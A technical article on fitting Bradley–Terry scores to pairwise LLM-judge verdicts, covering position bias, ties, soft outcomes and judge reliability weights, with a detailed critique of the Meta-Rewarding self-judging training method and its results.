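Splits are also the only thing that moves the weights away from one half when every battle has a winner, because a pair with a consistent winner adds one win in each position. In a tournament of eleven judgments, which has 55 pairs, a 60% share of first-position wins means 11 more pairs split toward the first position than toward the second. If all splits go to the first position and make up a fraction $q$ of the pairs, then $\omega_1 = (1-q)/2$, so each split counts for less as splits become more common. If every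 pair splits this way, $\omega_1$ is zero and the battle matrix is empty.

The weights directly affect the result when a pair has only one usable verdict. Suppose judgment A beats C in one order and the meta-judge's reply in the other order is unreadable. A then gets 0.4 if it came first and 0.6 if it came second, and C gets nothing. As intended, a win against the position bias counts 1.5 times as much as a win with it.

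### The example with position weights

In the three-judgment example, A beat B and B beat C in both orders, while A and C split. With equal weights the scores were +0.76, 0 and −0.76. Now suppose that 60% of wins across many such tournaments went to the first position. A's wins over B have a total weight of 1, and so do B's wins over C. If the first judgment won both battles between A and C, each side gets 0.4, and the condition for A becomes

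$$\sigma(s) + 0.8\,\sigma(2s) = 1.4.$$

The scores widen to ±$s$, where $s \approx 0.91$. If the second judgment wins both battles, each side gets 0.6 and the scores narrow to ±0.65. A is still the best and C the worst in both cases, so DPO would choose the same pair. GRPO's advantages are also unchanged, at 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Weighting can affect larger tournaments more. Pairs no longer carry the same total weight, so ranking by score is not guaranteed to match ranking by number of wins. A judgment that split its battles with several strong opponents loses part of the credit for those results. The spacing between scores can also change, which affects GRPO.

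The weights also depend on which battles are counted. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* defines them from the total wins in each position but does not specify whether the totals cover one answer or all answers. If they covered only the six battles of the example, and the judgment shown first won both battles between A and C, the first position would have four of the six wins. Then $\omega_1$ would be 1/3 and the scores would be ±1.05. That one pair would determine both the result and the correction applied to it, so counting wins over many tournaments seems safer.

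If the fit includes a penalty on extreme scores, this scheme also increases the penalty's effect. A consistent pair has a total weight of 1 instead of 2, so a penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the scores as much as one of strength $2\lambda$ would with unweighted battles.

### An explicit order term

The alternative is to put position bias into the model. When $m$ comes first,

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n + \gamma).$$

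$\gamma$ is positive if the meta-judge favors the judgment in the first position and negative if it favors the second. When two judgments are equally good, the first wins with probability $\sigma(\gamma)$, so a meta-judge that picks the first 60% of the time in such cases has $\gamma = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The fit can estimate $\gamma$ together with the scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model of this form instead of average win rates, with further terms for a judge's affinity for particular models and for answer length.

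The position weights approximate this model. When the winner $m$ came first, a win adds $1 - \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n + \gamma)$ to the derivative of the log-likelihood. At equal scores, this is $1 - \sigma(\gamma) = 0.4$, compared with $\sigma(\gamma) = 0.6$ when the winner came second. These values equal $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, so for a single battle between similar judgments, the weights give first- and second-position wins the right relative influence.

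For split battles the approximation fails. Let $d$ be the difference between the two scores. A split toward the second position has probability $\sigma(d-\gamma)\,\sigma(-d-\gamma)$ and one toward the first has probability $\sigma(d+\gamma)\,\sigma(-d+\gamma)$, and the two are related by

$$\sigma(d-\gamma)\,\sigma(-d-\gamma) = e^{-2\gamma}\,\sigma(d+\gamma)\,\sigma(-d+\gamma).$$

The factor $e^{-2\gamma}$ does not contain $d$, so once $\gamma$ is known, the position that won the split is not evidence of which judgment is better or by how much. The position weights still make the two kinds of split count differently, and the difference grows with the bias. The table gives A's score in the example, and C's score is the negative of A's. For the weights, the percentage is the first position's share of all wins, and for the order term it is the chance that the first of two equal judgments wins.

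| Preference for first position | No correction | Weights, split went to first | Weights, split went to second | Order term, either split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.46 | 1.51 |

The order term barely changes the scores when the bias is mild, but it doubles them when the bias is strong, because A must be well ahead of B to win in both orders despite it.

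*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives how much the scores shrink when a fit ignores position, even though every pair appears in both orders. Let $D = 2\sigma(\gamma) - 1$ be the first position's chance of winning minus the second's when the two items are equal. For items of similar quality, ignoring position multiplies the fitted differences by about $1 - D^2$. If the first position wins 60% of battles between equal items, this factor is 0.96, which accounts for most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.76 in the table. If it wins 90%, the factor is 0.36.

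Averaging a position-biased judge's preferences over the two orders shrinks small score differences proportionally more than large ones. This can change GRPO's advantages, which would stay the same if all differences shrank by the same factor. With a 90% preference for the first position, a true difference of 1 appears as 0.39 and a true difference of 4 appears as 2.56, so the larger difference looks more than six times the smaller instead of four times. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores usually cannot reproduce order-averaged preferences when the judge has a position bias.

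$\gamma$ can be estimated without comparing every pair in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Around this loop the score differences cancel and the three log-odds add up to $3\gamma$, which separates $\gamma$ from the scores. Cai and colleagues prove that the order effect is identifiable whenever the battles connect all the items and contain a loop in which the position effects don't cancel. The shortest such loop is a pair compared in both orders. The separation fails if, for example, A and B always come first and are compared only with C and D, because a high score for A and B then can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

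A developer could therefore run one battle per pair in mixed orders, with half as many battles, and still correct for position. However, identifiability only means that enough data would determine $\gamma$. The example's six battles give an estimate of 0.97 if the split went to the first position, more than twice the 0.41 assumed above. One value estimated from many tournaments with the same meta-judge would be much more stable, but it would need updating whenever training changes the meta-judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge's position bias grew between rounds.

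The order term improves predictions for real judges. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered prediction error (log loss) on held-out verdicts by 14–23% across four datasets of pairwise verdicts on language models' answers. On MT-Bench, the term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to first place, which matches its position in human votes.

### BayesJudge and the change of sign

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use the same principle in a system that combines verdicts from people and LLM judges. Their model has three possible outcomes for each pair of answers A and B: A wins, a tie, or B wins. The probabilities are proportional to

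$$e^{\theta + \beta}, \qquad e^{\tau}, \qquad e^{-\theta - \beta}$$

when A comes first, and $\beta$ changes sign when B comes first. Here $\theta$ is the preference for A, $\beta$ is the judge's position bias, and $\tau$ controls how likely a tie is. Swapping the answers leaves $\theta$ alone but reverses the effect of $\beta$. If $\ell_{AB}$ and $\ell_{BA}$ are the log-odds of A over B in the two orders, then

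$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA}}{4}.$$

For example, suppose a judge prefers A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second, with no ties. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so $\theta = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.45$. Without the bias, the judge would prefer A with log-odds $2\theta = 1.30$, or 79% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives only 75%, and this drop from 79% is the shrinkage that Liu and colleagues describe.

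If a judge sees a pair in only one order, the data determine only the sum $\theta + \beta$. Even with both orders, one pair gives little information about $\beta$, because a judge usually returns a verdict rather than a probability. The estimate of $\beta$ improves with more pairs because $\beta$ is the same for all of a judge's verdicts, while $\theta$ differs from pair to pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated comparisons with a known bias. The estimated $\beta$ was 0.01 for a judge built without bias and 1.40 for one built to favor the first position. They also estimated $\beta$ for three real judges on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries rated by people. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias, at −0.11. GPT-4o-mini favored the second position, at −0.57, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 did so very strongly, at −2.35. Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depended on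 the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these and the first both times in only one. A meta-judge with a bias like this would split most close comparisons. The results also show that position bias can favor the second text.

After removing position bias, one must still decide whose preferences the scores should match. When Zhang and colleagues used the combined system to predict the verdicts of individual human raters on SummEval, its accuracy was 65.3% for experts and 42.3% for crowdworkers. Without the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 43.7% for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers. Adding the judge's verdicts moved the estimates toward the experts' preferences and away from the crowdworkers'.

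### Ties

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* discards ties, while Liu and colleagues count them as half wins. This choice can determine whether finite scores exist. Suppose the meta-judge in the example had called A and C equal in both orders. With half wins, A and C each get one win in total, as in a split battle, and the unweighted scores are again ±0.76. Discarding the ties removes the only evidence that A and C are close. A has then won all its remaining battles and C has lost all of its own, so neither has a finite score.

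A tie can be counted as half a win for each item. Zhang and colleagues instead give ties their own probability through $\tau$. A tie is then most likely when neither item is preferred, so observing one still pulls the scores together, but how far depends on how readily the judge declares ties. A tie from a judge that often declares them is weaker evidence that two items are equal than a tie from a judge that rarely does.

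Zhang and colleagues prove that if a judge must name a winner, its verdicts are compatible with any underlying share of ties. When they turned true ties into random wins in a simulation, the estimated probability of a tie remained about 0.1 too low even after 1,000 comparisons. The meta-judge prompt in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* offers two possible winners and no tie. A split battle may therefore mean that the meta-judge found the two judgments equal, or that its position bias outweighed a slight preference, and the battle matrix is the same in both cases.

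### Strength of preference

Some prompts ask the judge how much better the winner is, and the scorer can then give a clear win more weight than a narrow one. The training method Behavioral Self-Rewarding weights its battles by preference strength.

Weighting a battle has the same effect as repeating its result, and doesn't specify how large the score gap should be. In the unweighted example, suppose the meta-judge calls A "much better" than B both times and each of those wins gets a weight of 3, as if A had beaten B six times. A's lead over B grows from 0.76 to 1.86. B's lead over C falls from 0.76 to 0.39, although no battle between B and C has changed. The split between A and C still limits how far apart those two can be, and with the heavier wins, most of that distance falls between A and B.

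The GRPO advantages change from 1.22, 0 and −1.22 to 1.40, −0.50 and −0.90, so training now discourages B, which it previously left alone. That may be reasonable if "much better" reflects a real difference, but the fit counts one strong opinion as three separate observations, so standard errors computed from the weighted matrix will be too small.

### Stated probabilities as soft outcomes

Another way to record strength is to divide one battle between the two sides. If the meta-judge gives $m$ a 75% chance of being better, $m$ gets 0.75 of a win and $n$ gets 0.25. The contribution to the log-likelihood is

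$$p \ln \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n) + (1-p) \ln \sigma(\varepsilon_n - \varepsilon_m),$$

where $p$ is the stated probability. For one pair alone, the best difference is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or 1.10 when $p = 0.75$. Unlike a larger weight, a more extreme $p$ specifies a larger gap and leaves the total amount of evidence at one battle.

Soft outcomes also reduce the problem of infinite scores. If the meta-judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.95, then A scores 1.91, B scores 0 and C scores −1.91. Recording the same preferences as plain wins gives infinite scores.

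This helps only if the probabilities are informative. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compared the two kinds of outcome using eight open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges. For each of 100 news articles in SummEval, every judge compared all pairs of 16 summaries in both orders. The researchers took each judge's preference from the probabilities of its output tokens and averaged the two orders. The soft fit used this average, and the hard fit rounded it to a win or a loss. They compared each resulting ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, scaled so that identical rankings score 100 and unrelated ones score about 0.

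Rounding helped for six of the eight judges. With Qwen2.5-7B on coherence, for example, the hard fit reached 51.4 and the soft fit 44.8. The two fits would rank the summaries identically if a judge's probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gap shows that the probabilities did not follow it. Judges with more cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, generally gained more from rounding. Their choice of the better summary was more reliable than the strength of their preference. When Qian and colleagues pooled all eight judges, the errors partly cancelled and the soft fit did better, at 49.4 against 47.3.

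If a meta-judge writes an explanation before naming a winner, its token probabilities may add little, since they are probably close to 0 or 1 by then. Written reasoning similarly narrowed GPT-4o's scores in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Sampling several explanations and using the share that favor each judgment would give a more informative $p$, but would take several times as much compute.

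### Weights for the reliability of each judge

With several judges, it makes sense to give more influence to the better ones. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\alpha_k$:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } m \text{ to } n) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)\big).$$

A judge with a high $\alpha_k$ almost always picks the higher-scoring item, even when the gap is small, while one with $\alpha_k = 0$ picks at random. The parameter works as a weight because each verdict contributes $\alpha_k^2\, p(1-p)$ to the curvature of the log-likelihood, where $p$ is the probability of the verdict. For two items of equal score, a verdict from a judge with $\alpha_k = 2$ carries 16 times as much information as one from a judge with $\alpha_k = 0.5$.

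Estimating $\alpha_k$ requires no human labels. One method starts with equal sensitivities and fits the scores from all the verdicts. It then compares each judge's verdicts with those scores, and gives a higher $\alpha_k$ to judges whose choices follow the score differences closely than to judges whose choices look random. It refits the scores with the new sensitivities and repeats the process until the values stop changing. In practice, programs usually estimate the scores and sensitivities together. Doubling all the sensitivities and halving all the scores gives the same predictions, so the scale has to be fixed, for instance by making the sensitivities multiply to 1.

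This scaling problem also makes $\alpha$ meaningless for a single judge, because rescaling the scores can offset any change in $\alpha$. The weighting therefore has no use in self-rewarding training, where one model makes all the comparisons. The method requires several meta-judges, or perhaps several prompts for the same one.

Qian and colleagues call their version BT-σ and write $1/\sigma_k$ for the sensitivity. They tested it on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, which contains 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over four aspects of quality.

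| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Hard outcomes, equal judges | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Soft outcomes, equal judges | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Hard outcomes, weighted judges | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Soft outcomes, weighted judges | 50.5 | 59.8 |

Reliability weights helped in every comparison, by about 1 to 3 points. On SummEval, however, the weighted jury of eight was no better in practice than the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, which reached 50.4 with soft outcomes. Someone without human labels would not have known which judge to pick, though.

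*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies the idea to judges that rate items instead of choosing between two. The probability that judge $i$ rates an item at level $k$ or higher is $\sigma(\alpha_i \theta - \beta_{ik})$, where $\theta$ is the item's quality. The thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ are low for a lenient judge and high for a strict one, so a rating of 4 can indicate different quality depending on who gave it. The fit alternates between estimating item qualities and judge parameters. It also uses correlations between aspects of quality, so ratings for relevance help to estimate coherence.

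Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested each panel on three datasets. With 50 items from SummEval, the correlation with human ratings was 51.8 for a plain average of the five ratings and 54.5 for AGORA. AGORA also raised the correlation from 71.5 to 72.8 on Topical-Chat and from 44.1 to 45.0 on a set of translations. These gains are consistent but small. Leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others gave 53.8 on SummEval and 45.2 on the translations, where it did slightly better than AGORA.

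A version for pairwise comparisons gives similar results. Ahn derived the comparisons from the same ratings, counting equal ratings as ties, and included a separate tie probability for each judge when that improved predictions of held-out verdicts. With 50 SummEval items, the plain Bradley–Terry fit reached a correlation of 52.1, adding sensitivities raised it to 53.6, and the full method reached 53.8. On the complete set of translations, adding sensitivities alone lowered the correlation from 35.9 to 34.9.

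The benefit of weighting depends on how much the judges differ and how much data there is to measure the differences. Ahn considers a simplified case with five judges whose ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If these correlations are known exactly, the squared correlation between the weighted score and true quality is 0.793, compared with 0.744 for a plain average. If they have to be estimated, the weighted score has an even chance of beating the average with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. Tournaments of eleven judgments are therefore probably too small to estimate reliability separately for each answer, and it would be better to estimate one sensitivity per meta-judge across many answers.

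### What the reliability estimate measures

A low sensitivity estimate can come from position bias. Qian and colleagues average the two orders before fitting, and Liu and colleagues show that this makes a biased judge look less sensitive than it is. Liu and colleagues estimated scores and position effects on one set of prompts, then estimated sensitivities on another, with and without an order term. The order term raised the estimate for 14 of the 15 judges they could compare, including Llama-4-Scout, whose estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Without the correction, a developer might drop a judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones well but also favors one position. The correction did not help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in over 99% of the matched comparisons and had an estimated sensitivity of zero even with the order term.

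A judge's sensitivity measures its agreement with the fitted ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that sensitivity should not be read as correctness. The results of Qian and colleagues on SummEval fit this reading. Estimated sensitivities correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles, and at 0.72 with how well the judge matched human ratings. The weights helped because consistency and accuracy usually went together in that panel.

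Xu and colleagues also simulated judges with different sensitivities and fitted the standard model, which weights them all equally. Its 95% confidence intervals missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around estimates that remained biased. When the model estimated a separate sensitivity for each judge, the intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. But the simulated judges all responded to the same true ranking and differed only in how sharply, so the simulation could not include a mistake shared by the judges.

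Suppose three meta-judges compare judgments A, B and C of the seasons answer. Each gives six verdicts, one for each pair in each order. Only one meta-judge correctly places the Earth's closest approach to the Sun in January, and it ranks A, which found the error, over B and B over C. The other two place the closest approach in June, so they rank C over B and B over A. With equal weights, the incorrect ranking wins by two votes to one, and the scores are −0.47 for A and +0.47 for C.

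Reliability weights make the result worse than equal weights, which at least kept the scores close together. If the scores follow the two mistaken meta-judges, the model can predict all 12 of their verdicts almost perfectly and treat the informed meta-judge's six as coin flips, for a likelihood of at most 1 in 64. If the scores follow the informed meta-judge, the other 12 verdicts have to be coin flips, and the likelihood is at most 1 in 4,096. The fitted scores therefore follow the majority, and the informed meta-judge's sensitivity is set to zero. If the model allowed negative sensitivities, it would count the informed meta-judge's correct verdicts in reverse, as evidence for C.

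If the two uninformed meta-judges had instead guessed at random, their verdicts would not have formed a ranking, and the consistent meta-judge would have received most of the weight despite being outnumbered. Reliability weights therefore protect against noisy judges, but not against judges that are consistently wrong in the same way. Qian and colleagues and Ahn both acknowledge this limitation. Ahn found that AGORA beat the plain average in 96% of the panels that contained two models from the same family, but this does not show that AGORA removes a shared bias, because the plain average inherits that bias too.

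One number per judge may also be too little to describe a disagreement. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a coding question: one correct but terse, one polished but with a fatal bug, and one incomplete. A coding expert prefers the correct answer to the polished one, while two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one. Pooling the three judges' preferences gives the correct answer only a 31% chance of beating the polished one, and more comparisons only make that result more certain. Weighting the judges by sensitivity changes nothing, because all three are equally sensitive to the consensus ranking.

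Yu and colleagues add terms for which judges depart from the consensus and on which items. In the example, these terms show that the expert disagrees with the other two judges about the first two answers. The consensus ranking still puts the answer with the bug first, and the fit gives no way to tell that the expert is the one to believe.

Cai and colleagues use a limited number of human comparisons for this purpose. They extract the main directions in which the LLM judges' scores agree or disagree, then use the human comparisons to find the combination of those directions that best matches human preferences. This needs much less human data than scoring every item from scratch. With eleven items and a single direction, the expected error from a given number of human comparisons is about a tenth as large, provided that human preferences lie along that direction. If every judge on the panel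 missed the January error, none of the directions would reflect it, and no combination of them would rank a judgment first for identifying it. For such cases Cai and colleagues also fit the human comparisons without restricting them to the judges' directions, and choose how much to rely on each fit by how well it predicts held-out human verdicts.

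## Meta-Rewarding: training a judge on its best- and worst-scored judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, introduced this way of training a judge. A single model writes the answers, judges them and compares the judgments, with no panel of meta-judges to weight and no human verdict to correct the comparisons. The method uses Bradley–Terry scores only to pick one judgment for the judge to imitate and one to avoid.

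### One round of training

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had made from human-ranked answers for their self-rewarding experiment. They then trained it for four rounds with no further human labels. Each round used 5,000 questions that a larger Llama model had written.

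In each round, the model wrote seven answers to every question and judged each answer eleven times on the five-point rubric. The average of the readable scores became the answer's reward. The researchers chose eleven because, in early experiments, using more judgments did not improve agreement with human rankings and sometimes reduced it.

From this material the researchers built two sets of DPO pairs. The first set trains the model to write better answers. They treated all answers scoring near the top as equally good and chose the shortest, and they rejected the longest of those near the bottom. The judge tends to score long answers higher, so always choosing the highest-scoring one would have made answers longer with every round. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the score range counts as near the top or bottom. If the best answer averages 4.8, the worst averages 3.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4,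 the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

The second set trains the judge. For each question, the researchers kept only the answer whose eleven scores varied the most, since the judge was least certain about it. They would pick an answer with a mix of 5s and 3s, like the one about the seasons, over one that got eleven 4s. The meta-judge then compared every pair of judgments in both orders, which takes up to 110 comparisons per question and 550,000 per round. Writing and judging the answers takes about 420,000 model calls, so this step more than doubles the total.

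The position-weighted Bradley–Terry fit then gave each judgment a score, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments became a DPO pair. The meta-judge favored long judgments too, so the researchers discarded pairs whose chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second. This filter does not correct the scores, so in the remaining pairs the chosen judgment may still have won because it was longer.

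Only the first two rounds trained the model on judgments, while the third and fourth used answer pairs alone. The researchers report that position bias in the meta-judge persisted and prevented further improvement in the third round.

### Effect on the answers

The baseline was self-rewarding training in the same setup, with answer pairs but no judgment pairs. The table shows results on two benchmarks that GPT-4 grades. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the grader's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has harder questions.

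| | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Meta-Rewarding finished ahead of self-rewarding on both benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals overlap considerably (26.8–31.2% for Meta-Rewarding and 25.3–29.5% for self-rewarding), and self-rewarding was ahead after round 3. The researchers give no interval for AlpacaEval 2. If each of its 805 questions were a simple win or loss, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference of 3.95 points would then have a standard error of up to about 2.4 points, and probably less because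 both models answered the same questions.

Some of the improvement over the original model also came before either method started. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6% on Arena-Hard, so the initial fine-tuning on human-ranked answers accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 points it gained in total.

Most of Meta-Rewarding's lead over self-rewarding on AlpacaEval 2 appeared in the last round. The lead was 0.58 points after round 3 and 3.95 after round 4, although neither method trained on judgments in round 4. A better judge could still explain this, because it would choose better answer pairs. But the length-control setting $\rho$ also differed. Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.4 in round 4, while self-rewarding used 0 (off) in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.1 in round 4. The researchers also stopped training at different points. In round 2, for example, they stopped Meta-Rewarding after four passes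 through the data and self-rewarding after one.

A stronger length setting in the last round alone does not explain the lead. When the researchers reran self-rewarding's fourth round with $\rho = 0.3$, its length-controlled win rate was 35.83%, almost the same as before. Its ordinary win rate fell from 35.37% to 31.95% as the answers got shorter. They did not run this check on the earlier rounds, so the lead may partly come from different settings there.

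### Effect on the judge

Training on judgments should also make the model a better judge. The researchers tested this on 190 questions and their 580 answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people ranked the answers. The model judged each answer eleven times, and the researchers compared the ranking by average score with the human ranking. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Spearman's correlation is averaged over questions.

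The paper also measures the judge's agreement with GPT-4 in two tests on answers by the original Llama model. One test uses 170 fixed pairs of answers for which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. In the other, the judge picks the best and worst of seven answers to each question, and GPT-4 then compares the two. Ties count as half an agreement throughout.

| | Agreement with people | Spearman's correlation with people | Agreement with GPT-4, fixed pairs | Agreement with GPT-4, judge's own pairs |
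|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 63.20% | 0.321 | 51.48% | 61.66% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 57.73% | 0.210 | 56.54% | 60.06% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 66.64% | 0.382 | 55.05% | 61.57% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 63.35% | 0.329 | 58.63% | 63.43% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 62.96% | 0.326 | 57.44% | 64.50% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 61.48% | 0.283 | 52.97% | 64.44% |

Agreement with people fell after the first round of judge training, rose well above its starting level after the second, and then returned almost exactly to that level. The 190 questions give roughly 600 pairs of answers, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, or more because pairs from the same question are related. The peak in round 2 may still be real. The final judge agrees with people slightly more than the self-rewarding judge does, so training on judgments may have prevented some loss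 of judging ability while the model learned to write answers.

The results with GPT-4 are also mixed. On the fixed pairs, Meta-Rewarding scored 4.5 points higher than self-rewarding, but each method's score has a standard error of about 3.8 points. On the judges' own pairs, the two methods tied. Judges are also hard to compare on those pairs, since each judge chooses different answers for GPT-4 to compare.

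The largest reported improvement over self-rewarding is 12.34 points, measured after round 2 on the judges' own pairs, excluding ties. Meta-Rewarding agreed with GPT-4 on 72.34% of these pairs and self-rewarding on 60.00%. The model had agreed on 73.51% before round 1, so Meta-Rewarding had not improved on this measure. It led because self-rewarding had dropped 13.5 points. By round 4, self-rewarding had recovered to 78.42%, compared with 79.33% for Meta-Rewarding.

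The 2024 preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* acknowledges that the gain in agreement with people did not last, and suggests that the model's own answers had become too different from the human ones in the test. It also lists as a limitation that the judge improved little at judging answers it had not written. The conference version has the same figures but omits both remarks.

### How the meta-judge came to prefer high scores

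After one round of training, the meta-judge's preference for judgments that gave higher scores had risen from 63.04% to 97.68%. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of wins for the one shown first had risen from 47.79% to 87.75%.

The initial preference for higher scores was mild in any one battle, but it can add up over the 20 battles each judgment takes part in. Suppose eight of the eleven judgments of the seasons answer miss the January error and give it 5, while three catch the error and give it 3. If the meta-judge picks the judgment with the higher score 63.04% of the time and has no other bias, each judgment that gave 5 would win 10.8 battles on average, and each that gave 3 would win 7.9. The highest Bradley–Terry score would then usually go to a judgment that gave 5, and the lowest would often go to one that gave 3.

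The judge learns from such pairs to give higher scores. The same model is also the meta-judge, and it apparently learned from the same pairs to prefer high scores when comparing judgments. If it prefers the higher score 97.68% of the time, each judgment that gave 5 is expected to win 12.9 comparisons, and each that gave 3 is expected to win 2.4. To be chosen, a judgment that found the error would need more wins than every one of the eight that gave 5, which is practically impossible.

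If the higher score always won, the fitted order would match the order of the awarded scores. Suppose $g$ judgments gave the answer the same score and $k$ judgments gave it a lower one. Each of the $g$ judgments wins its $2k$ battles against the lower group and at most $2(g-1)$ battles within its own group, so it has at most $2(k+g-1)$ wins. Any judgment that gave a higher score beats all $k+g$ of these in both orders, so it has at least $2(k+g)$ wins. Ranking by wins therefore sorts the judgments by awarded score, and a Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty gives the same order, with or without position weights. A 97.68% preference for the higher score allows only occasional exceptions.

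Battles between judgments with the same score then decide which of those judgments comes first. The published rates imply that these made up about 40% of all battles. If the meta-judge chooses between two such judgments only by position, and its two verdicts are independent, then with an 87.75% preference for the first position, 78% of the pairs would be split and the winners of the rest would be random. The chosen judgment would then be roughly a random pick from those that gave the highest score.

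Presenting each pair in both orders makes it possible to separate position bias from a judgment's score, but it does nothing for a bias toward high scores. Let $a_m$ be the score that judgment $m$ gave the answer, and let $\delta$ be the strength of the meta-judge's preference for higher scores. Adding this preference to the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \sigma\big(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n + \delta(a_m - a_n)\big) = \sigma\big((\varepsilon_m + \delta a_m) - (\varepsilon_n + \delta a_n)\big).$$

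The battles determine only the sum $\varepsilon_m + \delta a_m$ for each judgment, up to a common shift. Reversing the order changes a judgment's position, but its score is the same in every battle, so more battles in the same tournament cannot separate its quality from the meta-judge's preference for its score. That requires outside information, such as human labels showing how often the lower score is right.

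Some preference for higher scores could be justified if the judge is usually too harsh, but a 98% preference would be right only if the higher score were better in nearly every disagreement. That seems unlikely, since the judge's scores already averaged 4.1 out of 5 at the start. After two rounds the average was above 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric only adds whole points.

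This bias did not necessarily ruin the judge's ranking of answers, because raising every answer's score by the same amount preserves the ranking until scores reach the maximum. The judge agreed best with people after round 2, when it had learned from pairs chosen by the heavily biased meta-judge. The fractional scores may have helped by breaking ties, but agreement also rose when the researchers left ties out, from 61.98% to 68.33%. The chosen judgments in that round were mostly those that awarded the highest scores, so the improvement is hard to attribute to their accuracy.

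### Missing controls

Meta-Rewarding compares training with and without judgment pairs, but it does not test replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with a simpler rule or removing the position weights, so it does not show which part of the method matters. DPO needs only the top and bottom judgments, and a count of wins would usually identify them just as well. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the fitted distances help training.

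The comparison with self-rewarding also can't separate the effects of two changes. Meta-Rewarding continues to train the model to judge after the initial fine-tuning, which the baseline does not, and it selects the judgments for that training by their scores. A third run with randomly ordered judgment pairs would show how much the selection contributes. A fourth, with pairs selected only by the score each judgment awards, would show whether the meta-judge contributes anything beyond its preference for high scores.

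Most importantly, the researchers did not check whether judgments with high Bradley–Terry scores were more accurate than those with low ones. They could have run a tournament among the judgments of each Open Assistant answer, ranked the answers once by the scores in the top judgments and once by those in the bottom judgments, and compared both rankings with people's. This would have tested the reward directly, whereas the judge's later performance also depends on DPO, the answer pairs and the choice of when to stop training.

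### Rating judgments without battles

Silva and colleagues note that research on training judges with meta-judges is sparse. Of the four systems they compare most closely, only *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* fits scores to battles between judgments. Another of the four, *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), uses meta-judge scores to filter judgments but does not train a judge on them.

The closest thing to a replication is *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge, then sampled ten judgments of each item. Instead of comparing judgments in battles, the model rated each of its own judgments from 1 to 5, and the ratings determined which judgment in a pair was chosen. The researchers compared this with two other ways of forming pairs. One chose a judgment that gave the correct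 score from the training data and rejected one that did not, and the other used the majority score among the ten judgments.

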